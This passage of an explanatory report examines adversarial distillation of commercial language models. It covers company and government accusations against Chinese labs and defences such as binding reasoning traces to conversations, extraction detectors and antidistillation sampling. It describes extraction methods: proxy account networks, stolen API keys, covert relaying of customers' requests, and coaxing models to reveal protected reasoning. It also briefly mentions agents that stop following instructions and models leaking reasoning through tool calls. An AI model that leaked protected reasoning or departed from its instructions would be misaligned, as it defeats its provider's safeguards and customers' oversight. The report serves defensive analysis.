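With full probabilities, the loss is 0.7 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.887. With text alone, it is 0.693 when the target writes "so" and 1.609 when it writes "and", but it also averages 0.887 over many answers. Text therefore pushes the copy in the same direction on average, but with more noise, so the attacker needs more answers. The averages match exactly only if the provider samples tokens at a temperature of 1 and doesn't discard the unlikely ones.

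Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models, points out in a February 2026 post on the blog Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, that commercial APIs don't reveal enough for the original kind of distillation, in which one model is trained to match another's probabilities. He describes today's version as making synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model. Training on text also works even if the two models split words into tokens differently, which makes their probabilities hard to compare.

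Text is enough because the copy usually starts from a pretrained model. A strong base model has already learned grammar, facts and programming languages from trillions of words, and for many problems it can often produce a good solution some of the time. Training on the target's answers mainly makes it do so reliably. Pretraining also mattered in the attacks on BERT classifiers, where copies that started without it did badly. Fine-tuning also takes much less text than pretraining. Lambert says the data set of example answers used to fine-tune Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, about a hundredth of a two-trillion-token pretraining set.

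Attackers can also use a target model without making the copy imitate its text. In one method described by the Frontier Model Forum, the attacker sends the same prompts to the target and the copy, and trains a third model to tell their answers apart. The attacker then adjusts the copy until the third model no longer can. Other attackers have the target grade the copy's answers or explain its grading. The Forum warns that all these methods also have benign uses, which makes adversarial distillation hard to detect.

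Distillation can't replace all of training. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores for its attempts. The target model can supply the tasks and scores, but Lambert notes that the model being trained has to generate the attempts itself, which takes most of the computing power.

### What the companies reported

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its response) with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese labs. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. That month OpenAI told members of a House committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil US models, as Defense One (2026) reported. Google described an attack of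 100,000 queries on its Gemini models, according to Lawfare.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger figures. Anthropic named seven labs and gave counts for five. The counts cover different periods, so the last column shows a rough daily average.

| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
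| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Over two weeks in July, DeepSeek had 80 times as many exchanges with Claude as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train versions 3.5 to 3.7 of its Qwen models, focusing on software engineering and long tasks that a model does on its own. Several labs also tried to obtain Claude's reasoning traces, the working text it writes before a final answer.

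These counts measure how heavily the labs used Claude and are only a loose upper limit on how much of its output they trained on. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to have Claude clean up reasoning text that Zhipu had already collected. It also had Claude grade answers and filter training data. Moonshot passed some of Claude's answers on to its own customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved at least a portion of them. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and engineering.

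Zhipu first tried to harvest cybersecurity skills from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Fable's safeguards interfered so much that Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and another US lab's leading model, where its staff thought the safeguards were weaker.

Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence. In February it cited IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Anthropic traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In MiniMax's case, the timing of the requests also matched the company's public product plans. Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model.

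### How the labs reached Claude

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The labs therefore relied mainly on proxy services, also known as transfer stations, which resell access through large numbers of accounts. The operators open these accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and they replace accounts that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

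Some proxy services use stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify paying customers. The requests then appear to come from a legitimate company, which may also get the bill. An identity check when the account was opened would not help, because the real customer would have passed it.

A lab can also buy other people's conversations with a model. According to Anthropic, some proxy services and other intermediaries record their users' exchanges with Claude and sell the transcripts. SenseTime trained on such transcripts. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own, so Anthropic concluded that its purpose was to collect training data. The use of bought transcripts is especially hard to stop by looking for suspicious prompts, because the prompts come from people doing real work.

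Moonshot and DeepSeek obtained similar material by secretly forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Its customers believed the answers came from Moonshot's Kimi model. DeepSeek forwarded requests from customers who were using certain coding tools. Xiaomi apparently answered its customers with its own model, but saved the conversations and replayed them through Claude to produce training data.

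This relaying exposed the customers' data to a company they hadn't chosen to deal with. Anthropic found that the requests contained names, email addresses, internal company documents and working passwords, including credentials for a Russian government database.

Accounts that look unrelated may belong to one campaign, and one network may serve several labs. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts and moved to the second after Anthropic banned the first. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

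### The joint advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' model development, and add that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a hedged claim about awareness. The agencies do not say that Beijing directed the campaigns.

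For each company, the advisory names US models and the skills taken from them. The entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot don't explain how the agencies know this. The DeepSeek entry names twelve US models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them came out after DeepSeek had released both the original V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025).

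| Model named in the DeepSeek entry | Released |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The most likely explanation is that the agencies used "V3" and "R1" to mean whole families of models. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. V3.2 could have been trained on output from every model in the table. But the stated period would still be wrong, because three of those models did not exist until August or September 2025.

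The agencies may also have compiled the entries carelessly. The Moonshot entry lists both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, two names for the same model. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so distilling it would normally count as authorised. The agencies may have merged lists from several sources without reconciling them, or included models that DeepSeek used for something other than training V3 and R1.

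In the advisory, the agencies call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3 of December 2024, which came too early to have learned from any model in the table. DeepSeek may have distilled older models, such as GPT-4o, which is also on the list. But most of the list is not evidence of how DeepSeek built the models that made it famous.

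The agencies say that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Fable to train its Kimi K3 model. In its report of the same month, Anthropic describes only Zhipu as trying to distill Fable, and says that Moonshot sent the vast majority of its relayed requests to Opus models. Both accounts could be true if, for example, Moonshot bought Fable transcripts from a reseller.

The advisory recommends three immediate actions to US AI companies:

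- Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. Signs include new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and subscriptions with far more traffic than one person would produce.
- Subtly alter the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less to them.
- Share intelligence across model developers, cloud platforms and the services that route requests between models, to reveal campaigns spread over several of them.

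Altering the answers has the same drawback as poisoning a classifier's probabilities, since wrongly suspected customers get worse answers. The Next Web objects that these customers would have no way of knowing. But the attackers might notice, because the Chinese companies check the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures, according to the agencies themselves.

### Denials and doubts about attribution

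China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory's allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese companies. In April, the Chinese embassy in Washington had dismissed similar claims as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment, The Next Web reported.

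Chen and Li also object that the agencies provided no evidence. This objection has some merit, because outsiders can't inspect the metadata Anthropic relies on, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Shared proxy networks also make attribution errors more likely, because an account that carries one lab's requests may also carry another's.

Several companies and three government agencies have reached similar conclusions. This is weaker support than it seems, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and other labs, so the accusers may be relying on some of the same evidence. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) provides better independent support. It draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and reports that Chinese organisations were using output from leading US models in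 increasingly sophisticated ways. These documents make the general accusation hard to dismiss, though they can't confirm Anthropic's figure for any particular lab.

### How much of the models' quality distillation explains

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, accepts that Chinese companies distil US models. But in her April 2026 Senate testimony, she said distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. She pointed to innovation by Chinese researchers and to other ways of acquiring US secrets, such as hacking and recruiting staff. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, but it can't produce a finished model.

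Lambert reached a similar view from the February figures. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training. He still doubted that the data was crucial, partly because training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

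The September figures weaken the part of this argument that depends on scale. Under Lambert's assumption about the length of exchanges, Alibaba's alone would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Anthropic also says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved reasoning, coding and tool use with fewer exchanges than these labs had collected. It gave no figures for the improvements, so outsiders can't tell how much of a lab's progress such gains might explain.

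Other sceptics do not dispute the volume. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a June 2026 blog post, describes output from leading models as an efficient way to give a new model basic reasoning skills, but argues that Chinese labs would keep progressing without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would set some labs back temporarily, and that independent labs would suffer more than large technology companies with their own data. The best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, now also serve as teachers. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that this makes it harder to attribute an open model's quality to Claude or GPT.

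Recent crackdowns by US companies offer a partial test of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed that date. One unnamed source partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model. If the source is right, losing distillation helped delay a flagship model, but Z.ai could still improve its products without it. That fits Toner's assessment better than the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work.

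### Whether it is theft

US officials often call distillation theft, a description that Chinese critics reject. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai says the Senate hearing at which Toner testified applied an old American story about stolen intellectual property to a new subject. China's Ministry of Commerce alleges hypocrisy, saying that many US companies have distilled Chinese models. At least one US lab, Thinking Machines, has trained on a Chinese model's output. It used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

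Sequoia answers that others may legally learn from Kimi K2.5 because it is an open model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid equivalent use of their outputs. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, defends legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation but condemns large covert campaigns to take proprietary technology.

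A broader objection concerns the US companies' own training data. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing leading AI companies for training on their work without permission. A company that defends this training as fair has trouble explaining why others may not train on its model's output. One possible answer is that customers agree to terms of use before they see any output, whereas the reader of a public web page may have agreed to nothing. The two cases can therefore differ in law, but that won't satisfy an author who never consented to the training. Enforcement has also been selective. The ban on using outputs to build competing models is several years old, but Lambert knew of no action against the smaller developers who had ignored it.

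The word "theft" is used for several different acts in these campaigns. Using a stolen API key or payment card is theft from its owner, whether or not distillation is also theft. Training on answers in violation of the terms of use is a breach of contract, which is how Toner describes the three US companies' complaint. She adds that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means, but she doesn't settle the question. The case against the labs is therefore strongest on how they got access, and much less settled on whether they were entitled to train on the answers.

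### The White House memo and the sharing of attack data

In a memo on 23 April 2026, Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil US models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He named no companies. He acknowledged that models built this way do not match the full performance of the original, Asia Times reported. He also argued that their abilities may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

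Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* lists the memo's four commitments. The government would tell US companies about attacks and who is behind them, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The September advisory carries out part of this by naming companies, describing their tactics and recommending defences.

Penalties have been slower to follow. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require a public list of attackers and allow sanctions against them. In June, a panel of government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).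 In mid-October, Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had still not listed Chinese model developers over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it.

US companies had begun to cooperate before the memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies were sharing information about adversarial distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. The arrangement was limited because the companies were unsure how much information antitrust law allows competitors to share. Just Security argues that exchanging narrow security data, such as the signs of a fraudulent account network, would probably be legal, but cautious company lawyers would want to review each case. The Law Reform Institute, a US policy group, has asked the Justice Department and the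 Federal Trade Commission for a joint statement like the one they issued on cybersecurity information in 2014. In September, the three agencies behind the advisory were still urging companies to set up such sharing.

When one company cracks down on distillation, attackers may move to another company's models. In December 2026, The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that many Chinese developers were turning to Google's latest models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to distil.

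## Protecting the hidden reasoning of language models

Many language models write out a reasoning trace before they answer. Someone copying the model usually learns more from the trace than from the answer, because the trace provides more text to train on and shows how to get from the problem to the solution. For a programming problem, the answer may be a few changed lines of code, while the trace can also include the wrong guesses, the tests that ruled them out and the reasons for the final choice. Providers therefore often show customers only a brief summary of the trace, as Ding, Cui and colleagues note in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025).

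### What a full trace adds to a copy

According to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic found that a copy trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. A copy trained on summaries of the traces solved 71.8%. Training on full traces therefore reduced failures by about 30%. The copy trained on summaries still solved most of the problems, so hiding the traces makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it. The scores don't show how well a copy trained only on final answers would do.

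OpenAI published a similar comparison in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives the fullest account of the results in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). A model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same starting model, one on summaries of the reasoning and the other on the full reasoning. Both copies also had a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

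The table gives the copies' scores on two cybersecurity tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components. The token budget limits how much a copy can write while working on a problem.

| Test | Stage | Token budget | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
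| ExploitBench | After | about 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | about 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | about 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | about 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

With the large budget, the copy trained on full traces did better on both tests. Reinforcement learning did not consistently help the other copy catch up, even though it rewards any reasoning that works. It narrowed the gap on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 points to 7.8 but widened the gap on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8.

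With the small token budget, the copy trained on summaries did better, probably because full traces teach a copy to reason at length, which doesn't help if it runs out of tokens before it finishes. Full traces are therefore most useful to a copier who can run long computations.

OpenAI concluded that many full traces can pass on skills beyond the original tasks. The results support this, because the tasks were defensive and ExploitBench tests attacks. But these results come from one pair of copies, and OpenAI is still testing other starting models and training methods.

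### The July 2026 campaign

Attempts to obtain hidden reasoning were under way before these experiments appeared. Google's threat intelligence group reported in February 2026 that it had disrupted attacks on Gemini's reasoning abilities involving more than 100,000 prompts, according to The Hacker News (2026), a cybersecurity news site. That month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind finished answers, and that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's actual traces. Reasoning written after the fact may differ from the original but can still be useful training material.

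The campaign that OpenAI described on 30 September 2026 targeted the stored traces. A customer's program typically keeps the history of a conversation and sends it back with each new request. For the model to build on its earlier reasoning, the program has to send that back too. The provider therefore gives the reasoning to the customer in an encrypted form that the model can read but the customer can't.

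OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the operators induced the company's models to reproduce the protected reasoning as readable text, without breaking the encryption, entering a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations. Encryption could not prevent this because the models had legitimate access to the reasoning.

The activity began in the first week of July. 日本時事新聞 reported that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests on 24 and 25 July. That is an average of fewer than four requests per user over two days, so a cap on each account's queries would have had little effect. The number of requests that succeeded may have been much lower than 16,000.

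OpenAI attributed the core of the campaign to people connected with Moonshot, an allegation Ruberry (2026) also reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Some of the 4,000 users may have been unrelated customers of a shared proxy service rather than Moonshot employees.

### Tying a trace to its conversation

OpenAI and Anthropic have since restricted where a model can use stored reasoning. Anthropic calls its version preserved thinking (Claude Platform Docs, *Preserved thinking*). Each block of reasoning carries a code called a signature. When a customer sends a block back, the API uses the signature to check where the block came from and whether anything before it has changed.

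The first check is whether the current model may read the reasoning block. Claude Fable 5.1 can read reasoning from the older Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5 can't read Fable 5.1's. OpenAI has a similar rule, which prevents attackers from using an older, less protected model to repeat a newer one's reasoning.

For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the API also checks that everything before the block is unchanged since the model wrote the block, including the developer's standing instructions, the list of tools and all earlier messages. If anything has changed, that block and all later ones become invalid. The developer can choose whether the API then rejects the request or drops the invalid blocks. An attacker therefore can't take a block out of its conversation and repeatedly try it in different contexts.

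许 reports that Anthropic restricted Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning blocks so that they work only for the organisation that made the original request. This makes it harder for a proxy network to collect blocks through one customer's account and work on them through another's.

Anthropic enforces the check on earlier messages by default only for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Older accounts can opt in. An attacker with an older account, or an API key stolen from one, can avoid this check, but not the check on which model may read the block. Anthropic presumably made the exception to avoid breaking existing customers' software.

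Legitimate programs often change old messages. For example, a coding assistant might read a 5,000-line file, reason about it and find a bug. Its software might then cut the file from the conversation history to save money. This invalidates the reasoning that came after the file, and the model has to continue without it. Updating the date in the system prompt or adding a tool partway through the conversation has the same effect.

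Developers can avoid the problem by only adding to the end of the history. Both companies also offer their own way to shorten a conversation, and reasoning written after the shortening stays valid. Developers who do neither may get slower, more expensive and sometimes worse answers, because the model has to repeat its reasoning. Switching to a cheaper model for one step can also leave that step without the earlier reasoning. On Anthropic's API, that reasoning becomes available again when the conversation returns to the first model, if the developer has kept the blocks.

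### Detectors, identity checks and bans

Binding protects stored traces, but an attacker can also try to make the model reveal its reasoning while it works on the current request. OpenAI uses past successful attacks to train its models to recognise and refuse such attempts. The models must still answer ordinary requests for an explanation, and much of the difficulty is in distinguishing these from attacks.

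OpenAI also runs extraction detectors on requests and answers. The output detectors check the text that a model sends to outside tools as well as its answers. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) explains that a model could otherwise put its reasoning into a tool request. For example, a model might ask a customer's program to save a file containing its reasoning, which the customer could then read.

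Anthropic's extraction detector works in two stages. The first uses little compute and screens every exchange, while the second is more accurate, uses more compute, and examines only the exchanges the first one flags. Anthropic explained the advantage of this design when describing a related system that blocks harmful requests. The first stage can flag exchanges more readily because it doesn't refuse anything itself. If it wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate requests and the second stage wrongly confirmed 1% of those, the system would block only one legitimate request in 2,000.

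Anthropic says its extraction detector wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of honest requests. That rate is low for a single question but matters more for agents, which may send hundreds of requests in one task. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, a task of 200 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. OpenAI's November post gives no false-positive rate, so the two companies' detectors cannot be compared for their effect on honest customers.

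Identity checks are meant to stop distillers before they send any requests. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes distillers most often used to open fraudulent accounts. OpenAI now requires companies to pass a review before they resell direct access to its models, but not before they build a model into their own app. These checks make it harder to open accounts in bulk, though they don't stop the use of stolen keys.

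Bans limit how much each account can collect. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts over distillation, some of them less than two hours after an attack began. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and looks for links between accounts so that it can remove whole groups at once. Removing accounts one by one would achieve little against a campaign like July's, in which each user sent only a few requests. The joint US advisory describes attempts by distillers to switch automatically to another route after a block, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

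Anthropic also imposes tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since 24 September 2026, it has charged for requests that its safeguards block, but only when the safeguard has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Previously, an attacker could test many variations and pay only for those that worked. Customers whose requests are wrongly blocked are charged too, and the charge does not deter an attacker who uses a stolen card or key.

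Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. The company acknowledges that providers have a reason to do nothing, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers.

### How the companies measured the effect

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the new measures have reduced the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%. The figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens extracted, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report.

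This estimate comes from a live service with real attackers, which makes it more relevant than a laboratory test. It is also less certain, and Anthropic itself calls the evidence early. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the reduction as one in suspected extraction. If some attackers switched to a method that Anthropic hasn't noticed, the count would fall even though their extraction continued. Some of the fall may also come from attackers who moved to another company's models.

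The difference between a 90% and a 99% cut matters at this scale. If a campaign had been collecting 150 billion reasoning tokens, a 90% cut would leave 15 billion, close to Lambert's figure of 20 billion tokens of example answers for fine-tuning Olmo 3. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 billion.

OpenAI instead ran a controlled test in which AI models played the attackers. These models saw only what an outside customer would see, and they changed their approach in response to the target's replies. The table shows the average success rates across six kinds of attacker model.

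| Reasoning under attack | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The biggest improvement was for reasoning from earlier requests, which binding protects. But the models compared also had different defences, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the defences. OpenAI has started adding some of the new defences to GPT-6 Astra. Testing that model before and after the change would show their effect more clearly.

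Success rates this low would make a large campaign much less productive. If all 16,000 requests in the July peak had tried to extract earlier reasoning, about 8,600 would have succeeded at the old rate of 54.0%, compared with 32 at the new rate of 0.2%. To extract current reasoning, an attacker would now need about 111 attempts per success, up from four or five, and each failure gives OpenAI another chance to notice and ban the account.

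These calculations assume that real attackers do about as well as the simulated ones. All the attackers in OpenAI's test were AI models, so the results are weak evidence of how well skilled people would do if they spent weeks on the problem. An attacker who finds a method that works could also use it thousands of times before OpenAI responds, and a low average would not show this. OpenAI advises other developers to record successful attacks and retry them after every update, which helps catch old weaknesses that return but can't detect new ones.

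Neither company's figures cover distillation that doesn't need the original traces, such as training on final answers, summaries or bought transcripts, or having the target grade another model's work. A copier can also have a different model write plausible reasoning connecting a question to the target's answer. Detectors that look for leaked reasoning would find nothing to block in any of these cases. OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since 20 November, forbid using its models or their output to grade answers, create tasks or filter data for a competing model. The ban also applies to anyone who does this on another's behalf, but OpenAI must discover violations before it can enforce it.

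### Altering the traces to spoil the copy

A provider could instead show customers the reasoning but make it poor training material, much as prediction poisoning does with a classifier's outputs. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing the probabilities from which the target model draws each token.

For each possible next token, the method estimates how much training on it would harm a copy. As in prediction poisoning, the estimate comes from a stand-in for the attacker's copy. If p is a token's normal probability and Δ is the estimated harm, the new probability is proportional to

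p · exp(λΔ)

where λ sets the strength of the defence. A harmful token becomes more likely, but one that makes no sense in context starts with such a low p that the target will still rarely choose it.

The table shows the effect on a toy vocabulary of three words, where only "and" would harm the copy.

| Next word | Normal probability | λΔ | Normal probability × exp(λΔ) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
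| so | 0.7 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.43 |
| but | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.12 |
| and | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.45 |

The target now outputs "and" 45% of the time instead of 10%. Over a long trace, many such choices add up, so the copy learns from text that the target would not normally have produced, and honest customers receive that same text.

Savani and colleagues tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, comparing it with ordinary sampling at settings where the target was equally accurate. In a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, also called *Antidistillation Sampling*, a co-author described a target that solved 80% of the problems. Copies trained on its ordinary traces solved 62%, and those trained on the altered traces about 45%. The comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a provider would lose by turning the defence on, because it holds the target's accuracy fixed.

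The altered traces mostly looked reasonable but contained some strange insertions. The trace for one problem about schoolchildren and money included codes from a computer communication protocol. Such insertions would confuse a customer who reads the trace to check the answer. A copier could filter them out, and the co-author conceded that this would probably get around the defence.

Later researchers have tried to make the changes less conspicuous. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026) alter only a few important sentences, which are harder for a copier to find. Subtler changes are also riskier for honest customers, who can ignore a stray piece of code if they notice it but may be misled by a plausible false step when they rely on the trace to check an answer.

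*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes rewriting the reasoning to make it less useful for training and to plant a watermark that the owner can later find in a copy. Moonshot and some of the other accused companies publish their models or sell access to them, so a provider could check those models for the watermark and get evidence of copying that doesn't depend on account data.

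Ding and colleagues instead aim to reword traces so that customers keep the information while copiers gain less from it. If this works well, it would be better for customers than a short summary. But it is hard, because an explanation that a person can follow and check is often also good training material for a model.

### What customers lose when reasoning is hidden

O'Shei, who works on AI and robotics, objects to hiding the reasoning because customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them. An agent may work for hours, changing files and using other software, and its reasoning often contains the first sign that it has stopped following instructions. A customer who can read the reasoning may be able to stop the agent before it deletes something important. O'Shei accepts that written reasoning isn't always reliable, but argues that hiding it lets a faulty process run longer unnoticed.

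OpenAI says it withholds full traces because they can transfer dangerous abilities to models without equivalent safeguards. Skill at finding software weaknesses, for example, helps attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic makes the same argument about biology and cybersecurity. This is a reason to keep traces away from distillers, but honest customers still lose a way to check their agents, as O'Shei points out.

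A summary of the reasoning may be enough to show a customer that an agent has misunderstood its task, and the customer can also check the agent's actions and results. But the provider chooses what the summary includes, and the customer can't compare it with the full trace. The companies' own experiments show that full traces contain useful information that the summaries leave out. The companies measured the value of this information for training a copy, but it may also help customers spot an agent's mistakes.

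A provider could let vetted customers see full traces, perhaps only for high-risk work. This would restore some oversight where mistakes do the most harm. It would also make those customers' accounts and stored records more attractive targets, since a distiller with one stolen key could then get readable reasoning without having to trick the model.

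## NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0

Many of the measures that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted against distillation, such as identity checks, usage limits and account monitoring, are versions of what companies already do to protect other systems. General security standards list such measures. One widely used list is the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) from NIST, the US standards agency that published Vassilev and colleagues' attack taxonomy. NIST released the current version, CSF 2.0, on 26 February 2024 (NIST, 2024).

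The CSF is a list of outcomes that an organisation should aim for, and NIST lets the organisation choose how to achieve them. For example, the outcome "Users, services, and hardware are authenticated" means that an organisation checks who or what is connecting before it gives access. It could do this with passwords, keys or digital certificates. Following the CSF is voluntary unless a government makes it compulsory.

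NIST sorts its 106 outcomes, which it calls subcategories, under six functions.

| Function | Aim |
|---|---|
| Govern (GV) | Set the strategy and policy for managing security risks |
| Identify (ID) | Know the organisation's assets and the risks to them |
| Protect (PR) | Use safeguards against those risks |
| Detect (DE) | Find and analyse possible attacks |
| Respond (RS) | Act on an attack |
| Recover (RC) | Restore whatever the attack affected |

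Each subcategory has a code that shows its function and category. PR.AA-05, for instance, is in the Protect function (PR) and the identity and access category (AA). The numbers have gaps because NIST moved some subcategories when it revised the previous version.

An organisation can apply the CSF by writing a profile, which describes the outcomes it achieves now and those it wants to achieve. A company that sells access to a language model might write that it currently checks for links between accounts on its own API and aims to extend this check to customers who come through cloud platforms. NIST sets no thresholds, so another company could report the same outcome as achieved after far less work.

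NIST says the outcomes also apply to AI systems, but AI models and queries do not appear in any of the 106. A company that sells access to a model has to work out what each outcome means for its service.

### What an asset inventory should contain

A company can't add safeguards to an endpoint it has forgotten is still running. (An endpoint is a web address that accepts one kind of request, such as a chat message.) Asset management (ID.AM), which has seven subcategories, is meant to prevent this.

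| Subcategory | What it covers, in NIST's words | For a company that sells a language model |
|---|---|---|
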